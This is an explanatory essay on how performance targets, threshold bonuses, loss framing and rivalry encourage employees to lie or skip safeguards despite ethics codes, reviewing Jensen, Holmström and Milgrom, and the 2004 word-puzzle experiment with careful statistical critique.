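# How Performance Targets and Incentive Pressure Lead to Misconduct Despite Written Codes

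## Targets, incentive pay and written codes

Most large organisations use documents such as an ethics code or a sales policy to tell staff what they may not do to get a result, and use bonus plans, quotas and launch schedules to set the results they want and what happens to people who miss them. These instructions conflict whenever the organisation has forbidden the quickest way to get a result. In a much-cited case from the early 1990s, the American retailer Sears, Roebuck set its car-repair staff a sales quota of $147 an hour, and staff across the company began to overcharge customers and sell them unnecessary repairs. *Goals Gone Wild* (Ordóñez, Schweitzer and colleagues, 2009), whose conclusions other goal researchers dispute, reports that the chairman, Edward Brennan, later blamed the goal-setting process for an environment "where mistakes did occur".

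A performance target is a specific level of output, or a date, that an organisation expects a person or team to reach. A target with no money attached is a mere goal, while one that pays a set sum to whoever reaches it is a reward goal. *Goal Setting as a Motivator of Unethical Behavior* (Schweitzer, Ordóñez and Douma, 2004) illustrates the first with someone who means to run five miles today and the second with a salesperson who wins a trip to Hawaii for selling 30 cars. A written code is an organisation's own stated rules of conduct, such as an ethics code or a sales policy. At an AI developer, the code may be a safety framework, a published policy on which dangerous capabilities the company tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Misconduct means deception, or a breach of a rule in force.

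### Why organisations set targets

Managers set targets because targets usually raise output. In 1990 the psychologists Edwin Locke and Gary Latham reviewed nearly 400 studies of goal setting, on tasks including anagrams, sit-ups, sewing and welding. According to Schweitzer and colleagues' summary, people given a specific, hard goal, such as selling 50 magazine subscriptions, outperform people told only to do their best. The standard explanation is that a number focuses attention, and that people keep working to close the gap between their output and the target. A target also gives managers a definite standard for judging performance.

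The effect has limits. Goals do little for people who don't accept them, and they don't help on some complex tasks, perhaps because people stop experimenting. In negotiation studies, hard goals raised the individual's gains but lowered the joint profit. According to Locke and Latham, the effect also depends on the person being committed to the goal, able to reach it, and free of conflicting goals. The last condition matters a good deal here because a salesperson with a quota to hit and a rule against misleading customers may well have conflicting goals.

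Companies also use targets to plan, for example to set production based on expected sales. In *Paying People to Lie* (2003), the economist Michael Jensen accepts this use but argues that companies make their forecasts unreliable when they pay people to beat them, as they usually do. In one of his examples, a regional sales chief at a beverage company deliberately underestimated demand to make the forecast easy to beat, and the region ran out of its core product over a holiday season.

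### Threshold pay

Much of the trouble Jensen describes comes from threshold pay, which jumps when a worker reaches the target and so makes the last unit of output worth far more than the others. If a company pays its sales staff $800 a month for 100 sales and nothing for fewer, a worker who ends the month at 98 can gain $800 by faking two sales. If the company paid $8 a sale instead, 100 honest sales would still earn $800, but the two fake ones would add only $16.

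| Real sales | False sales needed to reach 100 | Gain under threshold pay | Gain from the same lies at $8 a sale |
|---|---|---|---|
| 98 | 2 | $800 | $16 |
| 90 | 10 | $800 | $80 |
| 60 | 40 | $800 | $320 |

In the typical executive bonus plan that Jensen describes, a manager earns a flat salary up to about 80% of the target, then receives a bonus that jumps at that hurdle, rises with performance and stops rising at about 120%. Managers just short of the hurdle pull income forward from later periods. One heavy equipment maker shipped unfinished machines from England to the Netherlands and completed them in a warehouse near the customer, at great expense, so that it could book the sale in the right quarter. Managers who have no hope of reaching the hurdle push income into the next year, since they get no bonus whether they miss narrowly or badly. Managers close to the cap also have a reason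 to delay income, because results above the cap earn them nothing extra.

In his Nobel lecture in economics, *Pay For Performance and Beyond*, Holmström (2016) gives the example of a salesperson on a monthly bonus, who may delay a deal until next month because this month's target is out of reach or because she has already met it. A straight-line commission removes that motive, because one more sale earns her the same amount whatever she has sold so far.

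Much of this gaming can be expensive even though it involves no false statement. Larkin (2014), in *The Cost of High-Powered Incentives*, studied a leading business software vendor with an accelerating commission scheme. Its salespeople agreed to significantly lower prices in quarters when closing a deal paid them more, which cost the vendor 6 to 8 percent of revenue. In one of Jensen's cases, the gaming became fraud when managers shipped fruit baskets that weighed exactly as much as the company's product and booked them as sales.

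Jensen proposes keeping targets for planning but removing them from pay, so that pay rises in a straight line from the first unit to the last. He cautions that straight-line pay still rewards lying and still needs good controls and heavy penalties. In the invented company, suppose each false sale has an expected cost to the worker of $30, counting both the chance of discovery and the size of the penalty. Under straight-line pay of $8 a sale, nobody gains by lying. Under threshold pay, everyone with between 74 and 99 real sales does, because even 26 false sales cost $780 and bring in $800. If weaker controls reduce the expected cost to $5, everyone short of 100 under threshold pay gains by adding false sales up to 100, then stops. Under straight-line pay, workers gain $3 from every false sale and have no reason to stop at any number. Straight-line pay is therefore safer only where the company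 checks well enough that a worker can expect to lose money on even one false sale.

Schweitzer and colleagues found that people with unmet goals overstated their results more often than people told to do their best, even when their pay did not depend on meeting the goals. Paying people to meet goals probably makes this worse. In *Immoral goals*, a review of such research, Ordóñez and Welsh (2015) single out the practice as particularly harmful.

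### The multitask problem

Even a commission with no threshold can do damage if the employer can measure only part of the job. Economists call this the multitask problem, after Holmström and Milgrom's *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991). Their leading example was the controversy at the time over whether to pay teachers according to their students' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to drop curiosity, creative thinking and writing in favour of the basic skills on the test. Holmström and Milgrom showed that the opponents could be right even if teachers respond strongly to pay and the tests measure basic skills perfectly.

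The reasoning starts from the fact that attention is limited. Time that a worker gives to one task makes time for the others more costly, so when the employer raises the pay for a task it can measure, the worker shifts attention towards it and away from the rest. The employer then has two ways to get more of a neglected task. It can pay for that task, which requires a measure of it, or it can pay less for the competing one. If the employer can count the first task without error and cannot measure the second at all, their equation for the best rate of pay reduces to:

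*best rate = p₁ − p₂ × d*

Here p₁ and p₂ are the values to the employer of one more unit of the measured and unmeasured tasks, and d is how much of the unmeasured task the worker gives up for each extra unit of the measured one. Suppose a sale is worth $10 to a company, a unit of careful advice is worth $12, and each extra sale reduces careful advice by half a unit. The best commission is then $4 a sale. If the advice is worth $20 a unit, the best commission is zero, and the company should pay a flat wage even though it can count every sale.

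In the extreme case, the worker cares only about the total attention the job takes, not how it is divided between tasks. Any commission on the measured task then draws all of the worker's attention to it, and if the other task is essential, a flat wage is best. This result assumes that people will do some work without an incentive because they enjoy it up to a point. Holmström and Milgrom use it to explain why home-remodelling contracts seldom tie pay to the finishing date, although delays are common and miserable for the homeowner, while commercial construction contracts often do. They argue that commercial buyers can specify and monitor quality, so they can reward speed with less risk to quality.

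Honesty can be treated here as a task that hardly anyone measures. A sales manager sees the number of sales but seldom hears the conversations that produced them. Holmström also models cheating directly as "manipulation", a second activity that raises the measure but creates nothing of value. The worker may dislike it on moral grounds, but the more strongly the employer rewards the measure, the more manipulation the employer gets and pays for. Even when the count is exact, the best rate of pay is below the full value of the work, because a slight cut from full value loses almost nothing in real effort and saves money spent on manipulation.

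Evidence that performance incentives can lead to misconduct includes both anecdotes and laboratory experiments. Holmström and Milgrom cite a ninth-grade teacher in Greenville, South Carolina, who in 1989 gave students the answers to statewide tests to improve her own performance rating. In *On the Merit of Equal Pay*, Corgnet, Martin and colleagues built a laboratory workplace where they could observe both real work and manipulation. In two experiments, they found that manipulation was pervasive whenever pay depended on performance.

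Employers can also forbid conduct rather than rely on pay to discourage it. Holmström and Milgrom treat constraints as a substitute for incentives, one that organisations use heavily where performance is hard to assess. A written code is such a constraint, and it costs far less than giving up a commission scheme that brings in revenue, but it depends on somebody noticing when people break it. Holmström gives the example of BP, which encouraged its exploration arm to be more aggressive before the oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico. He thinks this was likely one of several causes of the spill. Successful exploration is easy to measure, but it is hard to tell whether crews strictly follow every safety rule. A slight delay in repairing a backup system seems to carry almost no risk on any given day, so people under pressure accept it. An employer that cannot observe careful or honest work well enough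 to pay for it will often be unable to observe breaches of the code either.

### When a target can take the blame

Plenty of organisations have both demanding targets and dishonest staff, and the first need not explain the second. For the explanation to hold, a case needs four links:

- **A demanding target.** If nearly everyone can reach the number honestly, few people have a shortfall to hide.
- **A cost to missing it.** This may be a lost bonus or a lost job, but the embarrassment of admitting failure also counts.
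- **A result the person can misreport, or a safeguard the person can skip.** Staff at the eye-care company Bausch and Lomb reported sales that never took place. At Ford, which wanted a car under 2,000 pounds and under $2,000 on sale by 1970, managers signed off on safety checks of the Pinto that nobody had performed. Ordóñez and colleagues describe both cases.
- **Weak detection.** The person has to think that discovery is unlikely, or that the penalty will be small.

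Since 1 September 2025, a large organisation in the UK can be criminally liable for fraud by its employees or agents unless it had reasonable procedures to prevent it (law firm Clifford Chance, *Failure to Prevent Fraud*, 2026). The UK government's *Guidance for the offence of failure to prevent fraud* recommends that companies assess their risks with the "fraud triangle" of motive, opportunity and rationalisation. It lists "meeting targets" and financial stress under motive, and weak controls and inadequate oversight under opportunity. It also suggests that companies ask whether bonuses or commissions encourage fraud, whether time pressure leads staff to cut corners, and how likely anyone is to detect a fraud. The guidance does not establish that targets cause fraud.

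None of the four links corresponds to rationalisation, the excuse people make to themselves ("everyone does it"). A written code might help here, even without better detection, by making the excuse harder to believe. The UK government suggests that senior managers openly rebut such excuses and that companies may include the rebuttal in their codes of ethics.

Even a case with all four links may mislead, because some people would have cheated without a target. To account for them, a researcher needs a comparison group of similar people who had the same opportunity to cheat but no target. Experimenters can set up such a group, but people investigating after a scandal usually cannot.

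### Breaking a code, rushing it and rewriting it

Pressure from a target can weaken a safeguard without any misconduct. Suppose a company's code requires 50 safety checks before a product ships, and the launch date is close. If staff sign for checks they never ran, they have broken the code. If they run all 50 in three nights when the work used to take three weeks, they have complied, provided the code sets no minimum time. If management lowers the requirement to 30 and staff run 30, they have complied with the new code, and management was free to make the change unless a law or contract fixed the old number. Only the false signatures are misconduct, but the launch date may have caused all three responses, and customers might be no safer with the 30 checks than with the false signatures.

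A check may be so hurried that reporting it as done is false. A company that cuts its checks to 30 but tells customers it runs 50 is deceiving them, whatever its code now requires. Outsiders can learn very little about safety from the number of breaches when the managers who set the launch date can also rewrite the rule.

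## The 2004 word-puzzle experiment on unmet goals

Schweitzer and colleagues compared students with and without a target on a simple word task and let them all mark their own work in private.

### How the experiment worked

In each round, a student had one minute to make as many English words as possible from seven letters, such as EASCKIY. Proper nouns did not count, and each word could use a letter only once. The researchers set the target at nine words, the 90th percentile among 70 other people who had done the task earlier. Most students would miss a goal that hard in most rounds, which would give them the opportunity to falsely claim they had met it.

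The researchers then recruited 154 undergraduates and randomly assigned them to three groups. They told the 57 students in the do-your-best group only to make as many words as they could. They gave the 44 students in the mere-goal group a goal of nine words a round and called it "difficult, but realistic". Students in these two groups each received $10 at the start, regardless of performance. The 53 students in the reward-goal group had the same goal, but each received an envelope of 14 one-dollar bills. They could keep $2 for every round in which they reached nine words and had to return the rest.

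After seven rounds, the students checked their words in Scrabble dictionaries, with at least 25 minutes to do so. On a separate answer sheet, they ticked a box for each round to show whether they had made nine or more valid words. The do-your-best students ticked the same boxes, although nobody had set them a goal of nine words.

The experimenters left the room while this went on. The students wrote no names and put their workbooks and answer sheets into separate sealed boxes, so it seemed that nobody could check their claims against the words they had written. The researchers could still match the two documents without learning whose they were, because they had added a final round with a different set of letters for each student, and those letters appeared on both.

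### How many students lied

An overstatement is a tick for nine or more words in a round where the student had made fewer. The share of students who did this at least once ignores how many chances each student had, so Schweitzer and colleagues also gave each student an overstatement score, the number of false claims divided by the number of rounds in which the student made fewer than nine words. A student who fell short in six rounds and claimed success in two of them scores 2/6, or 0.33. Scores range from 0 for a student who never lied to 1 for a student who lied every time they fell short.

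| | Do-your-best | Mere goal | Reward goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students who overstated at least once | 6 of 57 (10.5%) | 10 of 44 (22.7%) | 16 of 53 (30.2%) |
| Average overstatement score | 0.03 | 0.08 | 0.13 |
| False claims in rounds with exactly eight words | 4 of 27 (15%) | 10 of 29 (34%) | 16 of 33 (48%) |
| False claims in rounds with seven words or fewer | 5 of 324 (1.5%) | 4 of 239 (1.7%) | 20 of 248 (8%) |

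I calculated the last row by subtraction from the paper's other figures. Most students were honest, even in the reward-goal group, where 70% never made a false claim although they could have done so anonymously and for money. The groups differed most clearly in how many people lied. Those who lied did so in an average of 1.5 rounds in the do-your-best group, 1.4 in the mere-goal group and 2.25 in the reward-goal group, but these averages did not differ significantly.

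### Lies or mistakes

Some of these false claims could be miscounts. To estimate how many, Schweitzer and colleagues looked at errors in the other direction, where a student had made nine or more words but ticked the box for fewer. Students gained nothing from these errors, so they were probably careless. The researchers calculated an understatement score in the same way, as the share of rounds with nine or more words in which the student reported fewer. If students were merely careless, the two scores should be about equal.

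In the do-your-best group, the scores for overstatement and understatement were close, at 0.026 and 0.035. Overstatement scores were higher than understatement scores in the other two groups, at 0.084 versus zero in the mere-goal group and 0.133 versus 0.025 in the reward-goal group. Removing every student who had ever understated a result left the main findings unchanged.

This is a good check, but it assumes that honest overcounts and undercounts are equally likely, and they probably aren't. Students write down words they believe are valid, so they are more likely to accept an invalid word than to reject a valid one. Cadsby, Song and Tapon used the same task in *Are You Paying Your Employees to Cheat?* and describe how this can happen. A student may be so sure of a word that they never look it up, or may count a singular and its plural as two words. Someone with eight valid words and one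 invalid one would then tick the box for nine in good faith.

Such mistakes should occur in all three groups, so they don't easily explain why students with goals overstated more. But they could explain part of the gap if a goal of nine led students to pad their lists with doubtful words. The researchers also numbered and boxed the first nine lines of each page for the students with goals, which made counting easier but may have encouraged them to fill every line.

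### How strong the evidence is

The study's main claim is that goals increase lying with or without money attached, but the evidence is weaker for goals without money. Researchers usually call a difference statistically significant if chance alone would produce one at least that large less than 5% of the time. A two-sided test counts large differences in either direction. Schweitzer and colleagues used one-sided tests, which count only differences in the predicted direction and so halve the probability. This is defensible because they had predicted that goals would increase lying, but it makes the 5% level easier to reach.

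| Comparison with the do-your-best group | Test statistic | One-sided p | Two-sided p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mere goal, share who overstated | χ² = 2.77 | 0.048 | 0.096 |
| Mere goal, average score | t = 1.76 | 0.041 | 0.08 |
| Reward goal, share who overstated | χ² = 6.64 | 0.005 | 0.01 |
| Reward goal, average score | t = 2.85 | 0.003 | 0.005 |

A two-sided test at the 5% level needs a χ² of at least 3.84 or a t of about 1.98. Both reward-goal comparisons meet this threshold, but neither mere-goal comparison does. *The Dark Side of Goal Setting* (Schweitzer, Ordóñez and Douma, 2002), an earlier account of the same experiment, used the two-sided p-value of 0.096 and called the mere-goal result "marginally significant". If just one of the ten mere-goal students who overstated had been honest, χ² would have fallen to about 1.9 and the difference would have missed the 5% level even on a one-sided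 test.

Besides being given a target, the mere-goal students read in their instructions that many students in previous studies had made nine or more words from the same letters, which invites comparison with other people. This may matter because Chao and Larkin (2017), in *Goal-Based Systems and Cheating*, found minimal cheating with targets alone and substantially more when they added social comparison or higher pay. Whether a target can do harm without a bonus is also important outside the laboratory, since staff at the American bank Wells Fargo cited pressure more than pay.

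### What the money added

Schweitzer and colleagues expected the $2 reward to produce more lying than the goal alone. The difference went in that direction but was not significant, even on a one-sided test (p = 0.17 for the scores). Schweitzer nonetheless told Knowledge at Wharton, his business school's publication, that reward goals give unethical behaviour "an extra kick". He may be right, but this experiment was too small to settle it. By a standard calculation, the data are compatible with any effect from a 10-percentage-point decrease in the share of students who lied to a 25-point increase.

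The two groups differed in more than the bonus. The reward-goal students actually reached nine words in 24% of rounds, so honest reporting would have earned them about $3.40 on average, while everyone else was guaranteed $10. Some may have lied because they had earned so little for an hour's work. But a false claim in this group also meant taking the researchers' money, which may have deterred some students. The experiment can't separate these influences from the effect of the bonus.

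The students also paid themselves from their own envelopes, so anyone could have kept extra bills without claiming extra success. Only one did, taking $9 instead of $8. Schweitzer and colleagues conclude that the lie itself helps people justify taking the money, because someone who has ticked the box can treat the $2 as earned. A simpler possible explanation is that a false tick made the missing money match the claimed earnings. The students returned their unearned money with their answer sheets, so whoever opened the envelope would have seen an unexplained shortfall, even if nobody could trace it to a particular student.

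### Why people lie about near misses

Of the 59 false claims in the experiment, 30 came in rounds where the student had made exactly eight words. Individual students also tended to lie when they were closer to the goal. The 22 students with goals who lied about some misses and admitted others averaged 7.46 valid words in the rounds they lied about and 5.00 in the rounds they reported honestly. Nearly all the extra lying in the mere-goal group, compared with the do-your-best group, came at eight words. With seven or fewer, the two groups made false claims about equally rarely. The reward-goal students lied more often than the do-your-best students even with seven or fewer words, though a few persistent liars could account for much of that difference.

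Money can't explain why students were more tempted to lie when they narrowly missed the goal. A false tick earned a reward-goal student $2 whether the true number of words was eight or three, and the answer sheet had no space for that number, so only the student knew how big the lie was. The students also faced no punishment. In the invented company with the $800 bonus, workers closer to the target had more to gain from lying because they needed fewer false sales, and each false sale added to the risk of punishment.

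Schweitzer and colleagues explain the results by comparing how it feels to lie with how it feels to admit failure. They suggest that claiming to have reached a goal brings some of the satisfaction of actually reaching it, while admitting failure hurts, but the liar has to live with having lied. A near miss makes lying more tempting because a small lie is easier to justify and because failure is more painful when success was easy to imagine, just as missing a flight by two minutes feels worse than missing it by two hours.

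Their 2002 account relied instead on prospect theory, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's theory of how people weigh gains and losses. If people treat a goal as the line between gains and losses, they see any result below it as a loss, and they dislike a loss more than they value a gain of the same size. They also care most about changes close to the line. Cutting a $100 loss to zero feels better than cutting a $2,000 loss to $1,900. Likewise, the ninth word should matter more to someone with eight than a fourth word does to someone with three.

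The experiment does little to distinguish between these explanations because the researchers did not measure guilt, satisfaction or regret. They asked the students with goals how committed they were to reaching nine words. More committed students made more valid words, but students who lied were no more committed than those who didn't. If students lied for the satisfaction of claiming success, one might expect those who cared most about the goal to lie most. But with only 26 liars in the two goal groups, the experiment could easily have missed a modest link between commitment and lying.

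Later tests of the near-miss effect have had mixed results. Cadsby and colleagues found it again with the same word task and a $3.60 bonus for each round of nine words. Another student marked each workbook before its owner reported a result. To reduce the problem of honest mistakes, the researchers could therefore count only the cases in which a student overruled a marker who had correctly found fewer than nine words. Students were still more likely to do this the closer they were to nine (two-sided p = 0.005). Some may have sincerely believed that the marker was wrong, although they had received a warning.

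In both experiments, however, the size of the miss depended on the student's own performance. In the master's thesis *Goal-setting and Unethical Behavior* (2018), Nishioka assigned it at random. Students managed a simulated toy factory with a target of 100 boxes and watched a graph of their output, which Nishioka had fixed to end at either 95.5 or 75. They then reported the final number from memory. Students who narrowly missed the target did not overstate their output significantly more than those who missed it widely in either of the thesis's two experiments (121 students, p = 0.07; 281 students, p = 0.93).

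Nishioka suggests that watching progress over time may have made the final miss less vivid. The measure was also different, because a student could count as overstating without claiming to have reached the target, for example by reporting 97 boxes instead of 95.5. Some students may simply have misread the graph. The near-miss effect therefore looks fairly solid for word puzzles with a yes-or-no claim of success, but may not hold for every kind of target.

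Schweitzer advises companies to avoid steep threshold pay. If a company offers a big prize for selling 30 cars, he says, someone who sells 29 should also get something good. That would reduce the financial temptation, but it might not eliminate the near-miss effect, because the mere-goal students had no money at stake and still made false claims in ten of their 29 rounds with eight words.

### From the laboratory to the workplace

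The experiment can't show whether extra output justified the extra lying, because output did not differ significantly between the groups (p = 0.12). Students averaged 5.46 valid words a round in the do-your-best group, 5.83 with a mere goal and 6.17 with a reward goal. Schweitzer and colleagues attribute the lack of a significant difference to the one-minute limit, which left little time for the persistence that goals encourage. Similar tasks with longer limits, such as three minutes, have shown clear gains from goals.

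Locke and Latham, the psychologists who had reviewed the research on the benefits of goals, accepted the result but asked whether it was typical. *On Good Scholarship, Goal Setting, and Scholars Gone Wild* (Ordóñez, Schweitzer and colleagues, 2009) replied that it was not, because goal experiments had seldom given people a chance to cheat. That reasonably explains why the evidence was thin, but it doesn't establish how common such cheating is. The paper also concedes that laboratory experiments are poor at measuring how strong an effect is in real organisations, because experimenters choose how much pressure to apply.

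The 30% figure therefore does not indicate how many employees would lie under a quota. A job is worth far more than a $2 bonus, which would suggest more lying at work, but most employees also face some risk that a colleague or an auditor will notice. Schweitzer and colleagues chose an anonymous task to resemble jobs such as consulting, where people report their own hours. They accept that goals may not significantly increase lying where others can see a person's output and hold them accountable for it.

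The researchers also did not test the effect of a written code. The students had rules for what counted as a word and instructions to return money they had not earned, but the researchers did not compare students given a code of conduct with students not given one. The experiment therefore does not show whether a code would have stopped a student with eight words from claiming nine.

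## Later experiments on goals, deadlines and rivalry

After 2004, other researchers still gave participants a chance to lie but varied the pay, the sequence of goals, the reason given for the goals or the opponent. Of all the features of a target, threshold pay is the one they most clearly linked to lying. The evidence on rivalry is also fairly strong, but mostly concerns lies told to the rival.

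### Targets, piece rates and tournaments

Cadsby and colleagues tested Jensen's claim that straight-line pay produces less lying than threshold pay. They recruited 158 business and economics undergraduates at a Canadian university for the word puzzle. One group earned 40 cents a word. A second earned $3.60 for each round in which they reported at least nine words, the same amount the first group earned for nine words. The third group competed in a tournament that paid $3.60 a round to students at or above the 85th percentile of their session. All of them could overrule the student who had marked their workbook, and nobody audited the reports.

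| | Piece rate | Target bonus | Tournament |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 52 | 56 | 50 |
| Valid words over seven rounds | 41.6 | 43.8 | 42.4 |
| False words claimed per student | 1.5 | 4.3 | 1.6 |
| Students who claimed any false word | 33% | 54% | 32% |
| Students who overruled a correct marker | 25% | 46% | 26% |

The target led to far more false claims but did not significantly increase real work. Cadsby and colleagues explain the lying with a model in which people weigh money against guilt. As in the invented company, a small lie near the target earns far more under threshold pay than under a piece rate.

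Under the model, piece rates don't necessarily reduce lying overall, because a piece-rate student can profit from any number of false words. One such student claimed 38 false words, almost half of that group's total. A company could catch this person by auditing unusually large claims. Such audits would work badly under a target, because nobody has much reason to claim more than the required number. Cadsby and colleagues therefore suggest randomly auditing people who say they reached the target.

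Students with a target may have lied because their pay seemed unfair. In a pre-test, nine words was the 85th percentile, so a typical honest student could expect the target bonus in about one of the seven rounds, earning roughly $4 against nearly $17 at the piece rate. But students in the tournament could expect about as little if they were honest, and they lied no more than the piece-rate students. Low pay is therefore unlikely to be the whole explanation. The target and the tournament also differed in two other ways, and the experiment can't separate their effects. Students with a target knew exactly how many false words they needed, while those in the tournament had to guess, and cheating in the tournament took money from a fellow student rather than from the researchers.

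A more basic weakness is that each pay scheme was tested in only one session, so anything peculiar to a session could look like an effect of pay. The result is also weaker on the strictest measure, which counts only students who overruled a correct marker in a way that could raise their pay. By that measure, 41% cheated under the target, compared with 25% at the piece rate (p = 0.079) and 26% in the tournament (p = 0.104).

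A bonus can encourage cheating even if it has no threshold. In *Cheating in the workplace*, Vlassopoulos, Prowse and Gill found that random bonuses made people in an online experiment cheat more but had no effect on their productivity. Removing the threshold from a bonus plan may therefore not be enough to prevent cheating if staff still can't predict what honest work will earn them.

### Repeated high goals

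Employees who reach one quarter's target usually get another. In *The dark side of consecutive high performance goals*, Welsh and Ordóñez (2014) gave 159 undergraduates five rounds of problems and randomly assigned them to high goals throughout, low goals throughout, rising goals, falling goals or an instruction to do their best. Students earned $1 for each goal they met. As in the 2004 experiment, they reported their own scores, which the researchers could secretly check.

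*The Potential Danger of Lofty Goals*, from the Notre Dame Center for Ethical Leadership, reports that students whose goals stayed high, or started high and then fell, falsified their scores significantly more than most other groups. Students whose goals rose did not. Harder goals create more shortfalls to hide, but if the falling and rising sequences contained the same goals, that wouldn't explain why falling goals led to more cheating. Starting high seems to have mattered. With only about 32 students in each group, though, the experiment is weak evidence for advising companies on the order in which to set targets.

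Welsh and Ordóñez attribute the cheating to depletion. In this theory, self-control draws on a limited resource, and people who have used it up are worse at resisting temptation. The theory goes back to *Ego Depletion* by Baumeister, Bratslavsky and colleagues (1998), in which participants who had to eat radishes instead of tempting chocolates gave up sooner on unsolvable puzzles. Welsh and Ordóñez surveyed their students between rounds and found that depletion statistically accounted for the link between goals and cheating.

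This account now looks weak. In 2016, a joint replication of the depletion effect by 23 laboratories, with more than 2,000 participants, found an effect close to zero. In 2021, a second project by 36 laboratories, with about 3,500 participants, found an effect almost as small. In a doctoral dissertation, *Extending the Self-Regulatory Model Linking High Goals and Unethical Behavior*, Welsh (2014) predicted that even a single high goal could deplete people and lead them to cheat on unrelated matters, but the results of the laboratory study "generally did not support the developed model".

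Despite the failed replications, the false scores in the 2014 experiment still need an explanation. Feeling drained may be a result of struggling and lying rather than a cause of lying. Habit may also explain the scores, since a student who lies about a hard goal in the first round may find it easier to lie about an easy one later. *Cheating on a Budget* (2026) reports a modest rise in cheating when groups of four played a reporting game for six rounds with feedback, which suggests that repetition may matter even without a series of hard goals.

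### The purpose of a goal

In *Reconceptualizing goal setting's dark side*, Welsh, Bush and colleagues (2019) compared outcome goals, which stress the result, with learning goals, which stress developing a skill. They studied employees who already had goals at work and assigned goals to students. Outcome goals, especially hard ones, led to more unethical behaviour than learning goals, which did not reduce performance. The researchers think outcome goals make people focus on avoiding failure, which leads them to cheat.

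In some of these experiments, the target stayed the same but the researchers told participants that they cared about their learning rather than the outcome. This substantially reduced cheating, according to Science Trends' *How To Motivate Employee Performance Without Motivating Unethicality*, a first-person account of the research. The result is evidence that a hard target need not do harm on its own. But participants could also take the message to mean that missing the goal would have few consequences for them. If a manager talks about learning and then ranks staff by sales, they will probably notice that missing the goal still has consequences.

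The researchers didn't choose which employees worked under which kind of goal, so a workplace that stresses outcomes could have more cheating partly because of the people it attracts. *Selection effects on dishonest behavior* collects evidence that dishonest people seek out jobs where cheating is easier or pays better. For example, financial advisers with a record of misconduct are more likely to join deceptive firms. Random assignment rules out this explanation in the student experiments, but those experiments don't show how large the effect of goals would be at work.

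### Commitment and excuses

*Motivated to disengage* (Welsh, Baer and colleagues, 2020) argues that earlier work put too much weight on the reward. It proposes that a high goal also changes how people judge a questionable act, through what it calls moral disengagement, which is close to the rationalisation in the fraud triangle. On this view, a salesperson with a quota lies partly for the bonus and partly because the quota has made lying seem less wrong.

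The researchers developed this model over three field and laboratory studies, and they treat commitment to the goal as a condition that affects how strongly the model applies. Commitment usually makes high goals more effective, so it could plausibly make them more corrupting too. But the students who lied in the 2004 study were no more committed to their goal than those who didn't, and Welsh's dissertation predicted a role for commitment in the study that generally failed to support its model.

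Moral disengagement is a more plausible explanation than depletion, partly because it fits the finding that people lie more readily about near misses, which are easier to excuse. It is hard to test, though, because people also make excuses after lying, so a link between excuses and cheating does not show which came first. The order matters in practice because a company can prevent a lie by rebutting the excuse in advance only if the person needs that excuse to lie.

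### Losses and penalties

A company can promise a salesperson $500 for reaching a target, or pay the $500 in advance and take it back if she misses. She ends up with the same money either way, but the second version frames a miss as a loss. Schweitzer and colleagues suggested in 2002 that people experience any result below a goal as a loss. Experiments on loss framing come closer to testing this because they change how the pay is described without changing the amount.

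In *Cheating and Loss Aversion*, Grolleau, Kocher and Sutan (2016) had 600 people solve number puzzles for pay described as either a gain or a loss. They monitored half the participants to get a baseline without cheating for each description, and let the rest report their own scores. People cheated more to avoid the loss than to get the gain. The laboratory experiment in *Loss-Framed Incentives and Employee (Mis-)Behavior* gave people other ways to recover their losses, and penalties increased theft without significantly improving performance.

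Pierce, Rees-Jones and Blank (2025), in *The Negative Consequences of Loss-Framed Performance Incentives*, randomly assigned 294 car dealerships to receive sales bonuses in advance or afterwards. Paying in advance seems to have done substantial harm, partly because it increased the incentive to game the scheme, although the estimates are imprecise. Such gaming may involve no deception, so the experiment is better evidence about bonus design than about lying.

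Companies also have less to gain from loss framing than early experiments suggested. *A reassessment of the potential for loss-framed incentive contracts to increase productivity* combined the available studies and found that loss framing raised output by an average of 0.33 standard deviations in the laboratory but only 0.02 in the field. It also found signs of publication bias, the tendency of journals to publish positive results more readily than null ones.

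These findings may apply most directly to targets that staff must reach to keep their jobs. Employees who miss such a target may lose an income they already depend on, rather than just miss out on a bonus. None of these experiments threatened anyone with a loss that large.

### Time pressure

People in a hurry might lie because they haven't had time to reconsider. *Bounded Ethicality* provides some support for this. In its first two experiments, people were more willing to seek inside information, and lied more in negotiations, when they faced a loss rather than a gain. In the third, this difference appeared only under time pressure.

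A better-known test is *Honesty Requires Time (and Lack of Justifications)*, by Shalvi, Eldar and Bereby-Meyer (2012). Participants rolled a die in private and reported the number for money. Those who had to answer within seconds reported higher numbers than those who could take their time, but the samples were small. Van der Cruyssen and colleagues (2020) ran two direct replications of the second of the paper's two experiments, with more than 700 participants in total, and neither found more cheating under time pressure. These results are considerably stronger evidence than the original, at least for this task.

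Neither result is much evidence about launch dates. A limit of a few seconds restricts the time people have to decide whether to lie, whereas a launch date restricts the time they have to do the work and is also a target they can miss in front of their colleagues. Someone with three days for three weeks of safety checks has plenty of time to think about honesty, but may still have to choose between missing the date and signing for checks that nobody ran. An experiment on this kind of deadline would need to vary the time allowed for the work while leaving people ample time to report on it. The 2004 word-puzzle experiment gave every group the same time limits, so it can't show the effect of changing them.

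### Rivals and ordinary competitors

In Cadsby and colleagues' tournament, strangers competed against each other and cheated no more than people paid a piece rate. Kilduff, Galinsky and colleagues (2016), in *Whatever it takes*, suggest that competition leads to more misconduct when the competitors have a history. They define rivals as competitors whose existing relationship raises the psychological stakes. Rivalry tends to develop between similar opponents who have competed often and with close results.

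The researchers first examined 2,788 matches in Italy's top football league between 2002 and 2009, treating teams from the same city as rivals. Referees gave an average of 6.03 yellow cards per match when rivals played each other, compared with 4.25 in other matches, and 0.50 red cards compared with 0.33. The differences remained after they accounted for league standings, attendance and each referee's record. Referees might still be stricter in local derbies, and many cards punish dangerous tackles rather than dishonesty.

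Three experiments dealt with deception directly. In the first, 70 students at Ohio State University advised a supposed student at another university on which of two options to choose. One option paid the adviser 80 cents and the other student 40 cents, the second reversed the amounts, and only the adviser knew which was which. The other student supposedly attended either the University of Michigan, Ohio State's great rival, or one of two universities of similar academic standing. In the next experiment, 101 adults played car dealers who had an offer of $25,000 for a piece of equipment and could exaggerate it to a second buyer. In the last, 243 adults imagined the same negotiation with someone they knew.

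| Share who deceived the other person | Rival | Non-rival | Acquaintance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students advising another student | 50% | 12% | – |
| Car dealers with an assigned history | 56% | 33% | – |
| Imagined negotiation with a real person | 47% | 25% | 19% |

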